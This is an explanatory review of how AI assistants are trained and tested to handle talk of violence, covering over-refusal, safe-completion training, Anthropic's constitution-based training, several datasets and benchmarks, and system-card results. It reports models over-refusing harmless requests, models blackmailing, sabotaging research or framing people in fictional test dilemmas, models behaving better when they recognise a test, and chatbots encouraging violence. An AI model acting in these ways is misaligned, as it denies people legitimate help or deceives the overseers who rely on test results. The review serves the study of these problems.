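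*DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked this kind of learning during reinforcement learning. The model's reward was close to its maximum after about 40 training steps, but unnecessary refusals kept rising for roughly another 60. With the reward already so high, the scores provided little signal for changing the model's behavior.

On a model with 7 billion parameters, standard reinforcement learning raised the safety score from 46% to almost 100%, but it also raised the average false refusal rate from 1.7% to 74%. The researchers then changed the training, mainly by adding harmless questions that contained the same sensitive words as harmful ones and rewarding helpful answers to them. The false refusal rate fell to 31%, with a safety score of 97%. Without those questions, their method left the false refusal rate at 70%, so the questions seem to account for most of the improvement.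 However, a model that refuses almost a third of harmless prompts would still frustrate a novelist.

### Showing the model the written rule

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) blamed some of these failures on the fact that models had to work out the rules from labelled examples. Earlier methods, including Anthropic's original Constitutional AI, used written rules to produce the labels but never showed the model the rules themselves. OpenAI's alternative had four steps:

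1. Train a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, to be helpful without using any safety data.
2. Give it safety-related prompts together with the relevant policy, and collect answers whose reasoning refers to that policy.
3. Remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the rules without seeing them.
4. Use reinforcement learning with a grader that can read the policy.

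o1, one of the models OpenAI trained this way, did better than GPT-4o both at answering harmless prompts that sound unsafe and at resisting malicious ones. Reasoning about a rule should help with the power-grid question, because the model can take into account that the question is about a film, even though it contains the word "attack".

However, a model can write out reasons for a decision it has already made. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, call this a "rubber stamp". They gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open models and found that the reasoning seldom explored a harmful line of thought. When it did, the final answer tended to be harmful too. They argue that a model should learn to consider both the innocent and the dangerous reading of a request, then answer safely. A small model they trained to do this balanced safety and over-refusal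 better than comparable open models. The four-model test used plainly harmful prompts, so it is only indirect evidence about how models reason when a question is ambiguous.

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour to the base model, meaning the model before deliberative alignment training.

### Safe-completion training

OpenAI built its next method on deliberative alignment. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) begins with a failure of o3, a model that OpenAI had trained to refuse harmful requests. It gave a full technical answer to a neutrally worded question, then flatly refused when asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious words. The model had based its decision on the user's apparent intent and given too little weight to what its answer contained.

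Safe-completion training teaches a model to choose between three kinds of reply. It can answer directly, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline politely and offer an alternative. During reinforcement learning, one grader scores how well the reply follows the safety policy and another scores how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two:

Reward = helpfulness × safety

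Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear reason for declining or a useful alternative, so a refusal can score well. The table uses invented scores to show how the formula applies to replies the thriller viewer might receive.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal that offers to explain how networks recover | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
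| General explanation of blackouts and repairs | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Explanation that also picks out the most promising weaknesses | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Working detail about a real site | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Because OpenAI multiplies the scores, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a safety score of zero, and a model can't earn much by refusing everything. If OpenAI averaged them instead, an answer with working detail would earn 0.50, nearly as much as the flat refusal's 0.55.

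The safety grader scores a reply on whether it would give "meaningful facilitation", which means making a harmful act materially easier. Step-by-step instructions, troubleshooting and suggested ideas can all count. Under the policy, the assistant should courteously refuse a user who clearly states an intent to do harm, even when the information would otherwise be allowed. These rules don't cover a user who names an installation and a date without saying why. The formula can't determine the safety score for that case, so someone still has to write that part of the policy.

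Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared GPT-5 with o3, which differed in many other ways as well.

| Prompts | Same model, safe-completion instead of refusal training | GPT-5 compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Similar safety, slightly more helpful | Safer and more helpful |
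| Ambiguous | Safer, slightly more helpful | Safer by 9 percentage points, and more helpful |
| Malicious | Similar safety, over 1 point more helpful on a four-point scale | Safer by 10 percentage points, and much more helpful |

Human reviewers reached similar conclusions on 2,000 prompts. When they compared models that differed only in training method, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained reply more helpful 30%. The share of replies they considered clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model.

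This is good evidence that an assistant can give more help without becoming less safe. It is weaker evidence about violent talk, because the results for crime combine violence with subjects such as hacking and biology. The graders also inferred intent from the prompt alone, and nobody checked whether they were right.

OpenAI was still using safe completion in May 2026 and had extended it to signs that appear gradually. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how OpenAI, advised by psychiatrists and psychologists, trained ChatGPT to notice when earlier messages change the meaning of a later request. In tests with long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm but only 16% for harm to others. The announcement doesn't explain the difference. It may be harder to tell from a chat whether someone might hurt another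 person, or the earlier model may have had less room to improve on harm to others.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the decision to refuse but adjusts the model's internal activity as it writes, so that the model explains its refusal and offers constructive alternatives. This could make a necessary refusal less insulting, but it wouldn't help a film-goer whose question the assistant should have answered.

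### From Anthropic's constitution to training data

Under its constitution, Claude should choose the best reply for everyone who might plausibly send a message, and Anthropic wants it to learn the reasons behind the constitution. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company uses such a text in training.

Language models first write many documents about the constitution, along with stories in which AI systems behave well. Anthropic then trains Claude on these, much as a model originally learns from books and websites.

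The next stage uses conversations. Anthropic divides the constitution into sections and has Claude invent situations in which a user wants advice on a difficult problem. Claude revises each situation, writes a reply, then rereads the conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrites the reply to fit that section better. Fine-tuning on the finished conversations teaches the model to explain why one course of action is better than another.

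The last stage is reinforcement learning, which rewards harmless behaviour in a wide range of settings. The link to the constitution is weakest here, since Kutasov and colleagues say they still need a way to ensure that rewards are consistent with it. A model could learn to consider everyone who might ask about blackouts, then partly unlearn this if the grader gives refusals higher scores.

The experiments support teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour. The researchers used fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training on examples that simply avoided the bad act reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%, while examples that also reasoned about ethics reduced it to about 3%. The advice conversations worked at least as well with far less data, but misbehaviour was 19% when the final rewriting step was left out.

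Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Yet Claude Opus 4.7 seldom discouraged violence in Moore and colleagues' small test with emotional chat logs. That result is a reason to add examples of violent talk to the general lessons, since talking to a person who fantasizes about revenge is a different skill from resisting the temptation to blackmail someone.

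### FalseReject and PsychoSafe

Two public datasets cover parts of the problem. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains about 16,000 harmless prompts that look dangerous, across 44 categories. One language model wrote the prompts to sound as alarming as possible while remaining harmless. A second judged whether they were unsafe, and several others responded to them. The researchers kept a prompt only if at least one model refused it and a final check confirmed that it was harmless. People also reviewed the 1,100 prompts reserved for testing.

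FalseReject's training replies identify the safe and unsafe readings of a question, answer the safe one, explain the concern about the other and end with a short summary. Fine-tuning Llama-3 8B on 1,300 of these examples and 12,000 general ones raised the share of useful replies on FalseReject's own test from 57% to 99%. On a separate test of harmless prompts, the share rose less, from 45% to 65%, so the model had probably learned some habits that suited FalseReject's style. It handled harmful prompts about as well as before. The format could still annoy the thriller viewer, who would have to read about a criminal interpretation of an innocent question.

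*PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) pairs 8,019 prompts with supportive refusals, for situations where an assistant should decline but the person may need support. Of these prompts, 1,377 are about violence and 1,740 about weapons. The rest concern suicide and self-harm, drugs, and sexual crimes. Each reply declines gently, suggests a step to calm the situation, points to outside help and ends with a few supportive words. The researchers wrote only 14 replies, drawing on methods such as psychological first aid, and reused them across the dataset.

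They tried the approach on Qwen 3.5 27B, first with written instructions and then with fine-tuning. The instructions raised its average score for refusal quality from 71.9 to 92.0 out of 100. Fine-tuning raised it to only 82.7 and made the replies less relevant to what people had said. The fine-tuned model treated some factual questions as crises, and it sometimes mistook victims or witnesses for people planning violence. The fourteen replies it was trained on were probably too few to teach it when each kind of response was appropriate.

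| Version of Qwen 3.5 27B | Harmless prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.2% | 59.0% |
| With PsychoSafe instructions | 24.0% | 78.5% |
| Fine-tuned on PsychoSafe | 3.6% | 17.0% |

These results come from XSTest, which covers a wider range of subjects than PsychoSafe. The instructions made the model more cautious with everyone, while fine-tuning made it less likely to refuse unsafe prompts outside its training subjects. A language model judged the quality of the supportive replies, and Barmina and colleagues didn't test whether they calmed anyone down. They also tested only single messages, so the results are weak evidence about an argument with a manager that unfolds over an hour.

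### A proposed training set

FalseReject contains alarming questions from harmless people, and PsychoSafe contains supportive replies to people whom an assistant should refuse. A dataset on speculation about attacks would need both, along with conversations long enough for a user's meaning to change. The design below is an untested proposal.

Training would start with 500 matched pairs of conversations, 1,000 in total, with the two versions in each pair differing by one sign of intent. Some of the worrying versions should use calm language, and some of the harmless ones should be full of violent words, so that the assistant can't rely on vocabulary to tell them apart. Another 250 long chats would each have two versions. In one, signs of danger would build up, and in the other, the same early signs would turn out to have an ordinary explanation.

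| Sample item | What both versions contain | What differs | Reply to reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pair | A user discusses a film about a blackout and asks how crews restore supply | In one version, the user has also said that the town deserves to suffer | A full general answer in the harmless version; in the other, a question about the remark and no help with causing a blackout |
| Long chat | A user returns to the subject for several nights | One user has stopped working and admires a past attacker; the other is designing a game with friends | Concern and a suggestion to talk to someone in the first; ordinary conversation in the second; no working detail in either |
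| Uncertain case | An employee describes a bad week and writes one violent sentence about a manager | One employee then takes the words back; the other says nothing more | Sympathy in both, with a direct question about what the employee means to do if the words stand |

Professional threat assessors would label the conversations. They would record what worried them, what reassured them and which reply they would choose. They could also mark a case as impossible to judge. The training replies should vary widely and include short reasons, to avoid the problems PsychoSafe had with its templates.

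If three assessors each spent ten minutes per conversation, labelling all 1,500 would take 750 hours, a modest amount of work for a large AI company. A set this small might still be useful, judging by how much Xue and colleagues achieved with 248 well-matched examples.

Developers should keep disagreements and not replace them with a majority vote. Suppose 60% of assessors think the employee is venting and 40% think he may intend harm. They score two possible replies:

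| Reply | Score if he is venting | Score if he may intend harm | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy alone | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Sympathy and a direct question | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

A majority vote would treat him as venting and reward only sympathy. Keeping both opinions favours asking the question, which would barely inconvenience him if the majority is right and could matter a great deal if it is wrong.

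### How the training could go wrong

The model might learn a new set of alarming cues. If most of the dangerous versions mention a date, it could treat dates as a warning sign and mistake a question about planned maintenance for a threat. It could also learn that game designers are always safe, which would reward anyone who claims to be one. Varying the signs would help, as would including harmless people who mention dates and dangerous people who offer good explanations. Keeping the same limit on working detail in both versions would reduce the damage from a false claim.

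Training too closely on known cases can also hide a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas resembling Anthropic's own blackmail test, and blackmail in the test fell almost to zero. But the model still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models that had broader training. Similarly, an assistant trained only on conversations about power grids might handle those very well but still reply poorly when the subject is trains.

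Rewards can come to favour caution because a company hears far more about missed threats than about unnecessary refusals. An attack may bring news coverage and a lawsuit, while the film-goer just closes the app. Suppose the penalty for helping a dangerous person is *k* times the penalty for refusing a harmless one. If the model can only answer or refuse, refusing scores better whenever the chance of danger is above 1 ÷ (*k* + 1). Suppose also that one in 1,000 people who ask the opening question is dangerous. With *k* at 100, the threshold is about one in 100, so answering scores better. With *k* at 2,000, refusing all 1,000 people scores better. Safe completion adds a third option, a general explanation, which can score well for safety whoever reads it.

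Using a grader that also covers harmless requests doesn't completely remove the pressure to over-refuse. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a grader, yet during reinforcement learning the model tended to get better at refusing harmful requests and worse at helping with harmless ones. A later stage of training reversed the pattern. In early versions, a larger model for teaching safe behaviour, trained on the same data, reduced over-refusal by 49% but did 3% worse on harmful requests. FalseReject found no consistent benefit from model size, but it compared finished models whose training may have differed in other ways.

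The assessors could pass on their own biases. They mostly see people whom somebody has already reported, so they may overestimate how many ordinary chatbot users are dangerous. They may also misread an unfamiliar dialect or a frightened description of unwanted thoughts. Keeping their disagreements in the labels won't help if they all make the same mistake. Developers could ask clinicians and people from the affected groups to review the labels, and add pairs of examples that differ only in dialect or diagnosis and should get the same reply.

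Even if every labeler agreed, their labels would be opinions about invented conversations, which have no outcomes to check them against. Developers could add real cases with identifying details removed. But a company usually learns what a user did next only if it called the police or an attack made the news, so these cases would over-represent the most alarming chats and include hardly any film-goers.

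## How the judgment can be tested

When people speculate about attacks, an assistant can wrongly help somebody who has shown signs of intent or wrongly restrict somebody who has shown none. A test needs both kinds of user, because an assistant can avoid one of these mistakes completely by restricting everyone or by helping everyone. *Killer Apps* included only users who seemed dangerous.

The two groups should also be matched closely, pair by pair, so that a model can't pass just by reacting to swear words or mentions of films.

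### Scoring 100 matched pairs

Suppose a developer writes 100 pairs of chats about blackouts. Both chats in a pair end with the same question, but in one of them the user has already said something concerning, such as that the town deserves to suffer. The developer counts a chat as restricted if the assistant gives less than the full general explanation it would normally give the film-goer. Two invented models get these results:

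| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Concerning chats restricted | 95 | 90 |
| Idle chats restricted | 40 | 5 |
| Difference | 55 points | 85 points |
| Pairs with both chats handled correctly | 55 to 60 | 85 to 90 |

The difference measures how well a model distinguishes concerning chats from idle ones. A perfect model would score 100, while a model that restricted every chat or none would score zero. Model A restricts slightly more of the concerning chats, but also eight times as many idle ones.

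Whether model A's extra caution is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to miss a threat than to restrict a harmless person. If a missed threat counts *w* times as much, each model's penalty is:

Penalty = *w* × missed threats + needless restrictions

| Weight of a missed threat | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 15 | B |
| 7 | 75 | 75 | Neither |
| 20 | 140 | 205 | A |

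The ranking changes at seven because model A misses five fewer threats but needlessly restricts 35 more people.

Half the chats in this test are concerning, far more than an assistant would meet in ordinary use. If only one chat in 1,000 were concerning, then in 100,000 chats model A would miss five threats and needlessly restrict about 40,000 people, while model B would miss ten and restrict about 5,000. Model A would be better only if a missed threat were about 7,000 times as bad as a needless restriction. A missed threat in this test is only a reply that should have been more careful, and most such replies would not lead to an attack, so that weight is harder to justify than it would be if the comparison were between a death and a wasted minute.

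Model A's advantage could also be luck. If the two models disagreed on only five concerning chats, all five would favour the same model by chance one time in 16. The gap of 35 idle chats is far too large to be luck. A developer who wants to choose model A for its caution should first test it on more pairs.

People who think an assistant should withhold only working detail could object to the whole measure. An assistant that gave everyone the same general explanation would restrict nobody and score zero, even though an attacker would gain almost nothing from it. Graders therefore have to look at what each reply contains.

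### What to score besides refusal

A reply can refuse and still give too much away. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes replies, framed as reducing harm, that refused the explicit request and then gave related practical detail. A grader who checked only for a refusal would have missed this problem. Anthropic also found Claude Opus 5's replies longer and more detailed than desirable in some conversations about reducing harm. For questions about the power grid, specialists could record whether each reply gave only a general explanation, discussed classes of weakness or gave working detail.

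Graders should also record whether the assistant noticed what had changed in the conversation, and they need a clear standard for judging this. In *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), clinicians scored chatbot replies to people at risk of suicide or self-harm. They agreed least, 75.1% of the time, on whether a reply had identified the crisis. The instructions did not specify whether an assistant had to name the distress or could show in other ways that it understood. A test on violence should specify this in advance, because an assistant that becomes more guarded without explanation may have noticed the threat without the user being able to tell.

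Tests should also measure how early the assistant raises concerns. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier in conversations than previous models did. For the user who names an installation and a date, a grader could count how many more questions about the site the assistant answers before it stops.

Asking a question and accusing the user need separate scores because a reply can do both. "What happened with the town?" only asks a question, whereas "I can't help you plan an attack, but what happened?" also contains an accusation. Discouragement also needs its own score, because the angry employee may not have requested anything the assistant could refuse.

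To measure consistency, testers can rewrite each chat in several ways without changing its meaning. Suppose a model handles any one version of a concerning chat correctly 90% of the time. If its mistakes were independent, it would handle five versions all correctly only 59% of the time, and a person who kept rephrasing would often find one that worked. Some of the rewrites should use different dialects. If a model restricts the same idle question more often in one dialect than another, testers who look only at a good average score would miss the unfairness.

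### Tests of mental health conversations

Mental health researchers have built tests with many of these features. K-Bench, DistressBench and CRADLE Bench mainly concern suicide and other crises, and none has a category for people who want to hurt somebody else. Their design is more useful here than their results.

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, September 2026) comes closest to testing a long conversation with an uncertain user. The researchers had GPT-4o play 200 patients in conversations of up to 20 turns. Forty presented no risk. The other 160 presented one or more of four risks (suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse), and the danger could emerge indirectly or grow as they talked. The researchers tested 33 models in 125 configurations.

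The models averaged 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement but 79.9 for exploring the risk, where scores ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. Many models therefore responded sensibly to a danger without finding out much about it. This weakness would matter with the employee, because the assistant can only learn whether his violent sentence was venting by asking what he means to do.

GPT-4o also graded the conversations. To check its grades, six clinicians rated 151 transcripts. GPT-4o matched their consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians matched each other on 89.4%. This does not show that GPT-4o was better than a clinician, because a consensus smooths out individual mistakes and is therefore easier to match than one clinician's ratings.

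The 94.2% is also a poor measure of false alarms, because about 60% of the comparisons concerned risks that the clinicians had already judged to be active, and the rest covered general matters such as ethics and respect for boundaries. The ratings of risk severity did cover every transcript, and the judge matched the consensus on 82.5% of them. Pairs of clinicians gave the same severity rating in 75.3% of comparisons, but in only 65.7% of those about suicide. If experts disagree this much about a familiar danger, a test on violent talk should include cases where more than one reply is acceptable.

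DistressBench, published in October 2026, has a better way of scoring individual replies. Clinicians wrote the user's side of 718 conversations and a separate list of criteria for each. Every criterion is a yes-or-no question with a weight from 1 to 20, and the score is the share of the total weight that the reply earns. For the employee, asking what he means to do might have a weight of 20, while acknowledging his bad week and suggesting that he talk to a friend might each have 10. A reply that did only the last two would score 50%.

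The median score among the 25 models was 71.4%, and the best was 88.4%. Most models avoided harmful content and moralizing, but the median model met only 46% of the criteria for calming the situation. Even when a model met every criterion for recognizing a crisis, it left out at least one recommended step towards outside help 35.3% of the time. Counting refusals would not have revealed these omissions, since the model had neither refused nor said anything harmful.

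Models averaged 74.2% on single messages and 68.5% on longer conversations, most of which had three user messages. The longer conversations covered different situations, so length may not explain the gap. Rein and colleagues do not explain it, because their clinicians could not label the safety of individual turns reliably enough. They also supply 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which people tried to make one model misbehave. Reviewers found at least one violation in 18 of them, most often flattering engagement with what the user wanted. The user who returns every night would have conversations more like these than like a three-message exchange.

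*CRADLE BENCH* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, October 2025) tests whether a model can recognize a crisis, without asking it to reply. Mental health professionals labeled 600 Reddit posts for suicidal thoughts, self-harm, and several kinds of abuse and sexual violence. They found no crisis in 186 posts. Many posts came from forums about depression, loneliness and abuse, so those without a crisis are a harder test than cheerful questions would be.

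The labels also distinguish a continuing crisis from a past one. An assistant needs to make the same distinction with violent thoughts, because a user who says he wanted to kill a bully at school may be describing something he got over years ago. Claude Sonnet 4 gave exactly the right set of labels for 82.2% of posts, GPT-5 for 81.8%, and the small model Llama-3.1-8B for 50.2%. A majority vote of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was right for 84.5%, so combining the models corrected only a few of their mistakes.

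### Simulated homicide cases

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, November 2025) covers violence towards others. The study started from 18 reported cases in which chatbots had apparently contributed to serious harm, three of which involved homicide or violence towards others. GPT-5 then varied the user's age, gender, income and circumstances to produce 360 homicide scenarios, along with 1,800 on addiction, anorexia, depression, psychosis and suicide.

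Each homicide scenario moved through five stages, from learning or witnessing violence, through justifying it, to systematic cruelty. GPT-5 wrote three to five user messages for each stage, and a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether each reply made harm less likely, made it more likely or had little effect. Across the four models tested, homicide and addiction had the worst results. GPT-5-mini judged that 54.7% of the non-neutral replies in homicide scenarios made harm more likely.

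| Model at the final homicide stage | Made harm less likely | Made harm more likely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 7.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21.8% | 34.4% |
| Sao10K Euryale, often used for role-play | 7.2% | 86.5% |

In one scenario, a teenage girl wrote that she had shoved her father, who hit a table and went quiet. Gemma and Euryale praised her for standing up for herself. GPT-5 asked whether he was conscious and breathing and told her to call emergency services. Llama replied only "I can't help with that," which GPT-5-mini marked as neutral. A test of refusals would have counted Llama's reply as a success, even though the father might have been injured.

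GPT-5 handled early signs less well than obvious ones. Across all six subjects, it made harm less likely in 76.4% of its replies at the first stage and 89.4% at the third. A test with only explicit threats would have made it look better than it was.

The study has serious weaknesses as a test of judgment. Every scenario was heading towards harm, so a model that treated all its users as dangerous would not have been penalized. GPT-5-mini, which graded the replies, was given a description of the scenario that included the expected outcome, but not the earlier conversation. It may therefore have condemned replies that would have seemed reasonable to someone who did not know the outcome. GPT-5 had an advantage because it wrote the users' messages and GPT-5-mini is from the same family. It may have been the best of the four, but a judge from another company would have made the result more convincing.

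Moore and colleagues' *DelusionEval* tested newer models on excerpts from real chats, but its excerpts on violence came from only four users. The two studies are a much weaker basis for judging replies to violent thoughts about others than the clinical tests are for judging replies about suicide.

### What Anthropic's system cards report

Developers also run their own tests before a release. The tests described in Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. They include clearly harmful, clearly harmless and ambiguous requests, as well as long conversations. Anthropic ran the tests twice, once without a system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model before every chat) and once with nearly the same system prompt as on Claude.ai.

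| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | No system prompt | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful requests: replies that gave no harmful help | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Clearly harmless requests: refusals | 0% | 0.34% |
| Single messages suggesting a risk of suicide or self-harm: harmless replies | 99.30% | 100% |
| Long conversations about suicide and self-harm: appropriate throughout | 60% | 94% |

The scores in the first two rows are close to perfect, but those rows cover requests that are clearly harmful or clearly harmless. The card gives no score for ambiguous requests, which include the cases of the angry employee and the nightly visitor. The harmful and harmless requests also aren't matched pairs, so a model could tell many of them apart by subject.

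The overall figures also hide weaker results on violence. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to clearly harmful requests slightly less often than Claude Opus 5 did. Requests about illegal drugs caused most of the drop, but requests about targeted violence also contributed. In long conversations about violent extremism, Fable 5.1 did worse than its predecessor, Claude Mythos 5.

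Anthropic's policy experts read the conversations and found two habits that could not be seen in the percentages. Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Neither habit was widespread, and the instructions on Claude.ai reduced both. Fable 5.1 was also slightly more willing than Mythos 5 to speak as an extremist when the user called the request academic or historical. A matched-pair test could check for these behaviors directly by having the user repeat a refused question ten messages later or add a scholarly excuse.

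Fable 5.1 may have scored low on long conversations because its judgment deteriorated as they went on, or simply because its ordinary mistakes added up. A conversation passes only if the model behaves appropriately throughout, so each extra reply is another chance to fail. An assistant that replied well 95% of the time would get through ten replies without an error about 60% of the time, if its mistakes were independent. Scoring each reply as well as the whole conversation would help to separate these explanations.

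Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model rarely refused harmless requests and was broadly comparable to Opus 5. In long conversations, it had improved on the subject of biological weapons but become worse on surveillance and covert influence campaigns. Such changes are a reason to report results for violence separately, since an unchanged average can hide a decline in one subject.

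### Whether simulated users behave like real ones

Most of these tests depend on invented users, who may be easier to understand than real people. Vowels and colleagues compared their simulated patients with 50 real conversations and found similar language. But those conversations came from studies that excluded people at risk, so the comparison could not show whether the simulated patients sounded like people in danger.

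DistressBench and the homicide study also fixed the user's messages in advance. A real employee might calm down after a kind reply or leave after a cold one, but a scripted employee sends the same next message either way. These tests can therefore show whether a reply looks good to a grader, but not whether it changes the conversation.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support. Four of the six researchers work for the company that makes Ash. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for thoughts of self-harm, which a researcher writing test cases would be unlikely to think of. The chatbot's safety system missed later messages that used only the code.

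To check their automated judge, Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians read 600 conversations chosen at random. Only six contained a confirmed risk of suicide or self-harm. The judge flagged all six, along with five harmless conversations. With so few real cases, its true detection rate could be as low as 54%.

Auditing violent intent this way would be far harder. If one conversation in 100,000 involved a real intention to attack someone, clinicians would have to read about 600,000 random conversations to find six. Companies can instead review the chats their systems flag, but those reviews cannot show what the systems missed. Reviewing both flagged chats and a large random sample would at least show how often harmless people receive guarded replies.

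### Judges that make the same mistakes

An automated judge may approve a bad reply because it would have made the same mistake. The risk is greatest when one model, or one family of models, fills several roles, as GPT-4o did in K-Bench. If GPT-4o associated a certain phrase with danger, it could put the phrase into a dangerous patient's messages and then give a higher score to any model that reacted to it. Anthropic similarly used Claude Opus 4.6 to play the users in long conversations with newer Claude models.

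Human labels can also shift towards models' answers. After the main labelling for CRADLE Bench, an expert re-examined 131 posts whose labels differed from the answers of GPT and Claude models. This probably corrected some errors, but errors that the models shared with the original labellers would not have triggered the review. The researchers then used the revised labels to score models from the same two families.

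DistressBench reduces the problem by using a panel of three judge models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. A second panel of entirely different judges ranked the tested models almost identically. The first panel also agreed with individual clinicians more closely than the clinicians agreed with one another. But all the judges learned from overlapping text and could share a bias about a dialect or a diagnosis. Human experts should therefore grade a random sample of replies without seeing the automated scores, and the sample should include replies on which all the judges agreed.

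### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave better if something about a conversation suggests a test. Matched pairs are especially vulnerable to this problem, because a chat with one neat warning sign followed by a question about power grids looks like something a researcher wrote. A model could become careful with such chats and remain careless when a user makes the same threat halfway through a rambling complaint about parking.

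K-Bench withholds its working materials and DistressBench withholds half its conversations, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on the answers. But a model may still recognize the style of a test question it has never seen. Testers can make recognition harder by placing the warning sign in a long, untidy conversation and surrounding the test chats with ordinary ones. They can also compare test results with later audits of real chats, as Stamatis and colleagues did for suicide and self-harm. A large gap would suggest that the test was unrealistic or that the model had recognized it.

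### The missing outcomes

Even a realistic test with excellent judges measures only whether experts approve of a reply, not whether the reply made violence less likely. For example, in the audit of Ash, three conversations counted as failures because the chatbot gave no crisis resources. In one of them, the user wrote afterwards that the urge to self-harm had gone. The reply may have helped, or the urge may have passed by itself, but the conversation counted as a failure either way.

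An experiment that measures attacks directly is almost impossible. Suppose one in 100,000 people who speculate about attack methods would go on to attack someone, and a better reply would halve that rate. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement would need nearly five million people in each group, and the researchers would have to find out whether each of them attacked anyone. It would also be unethical to give some of them a reply the researchers believed was dangerous.

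Companies could study more immediate outcomes by randomly giving users one of two replies that experts consider equally safe, such as sympathy alone or sympathy with a question. They could then compare how many users explain themselves, take back a threat or agree to talk to someone, and later survey harmless users about whether they felt accused. These results would help a developer choose between replies to the angry employee, although a user who says he has calmed down may still be angry, and one who closes the chat may have left to talk to a friend.
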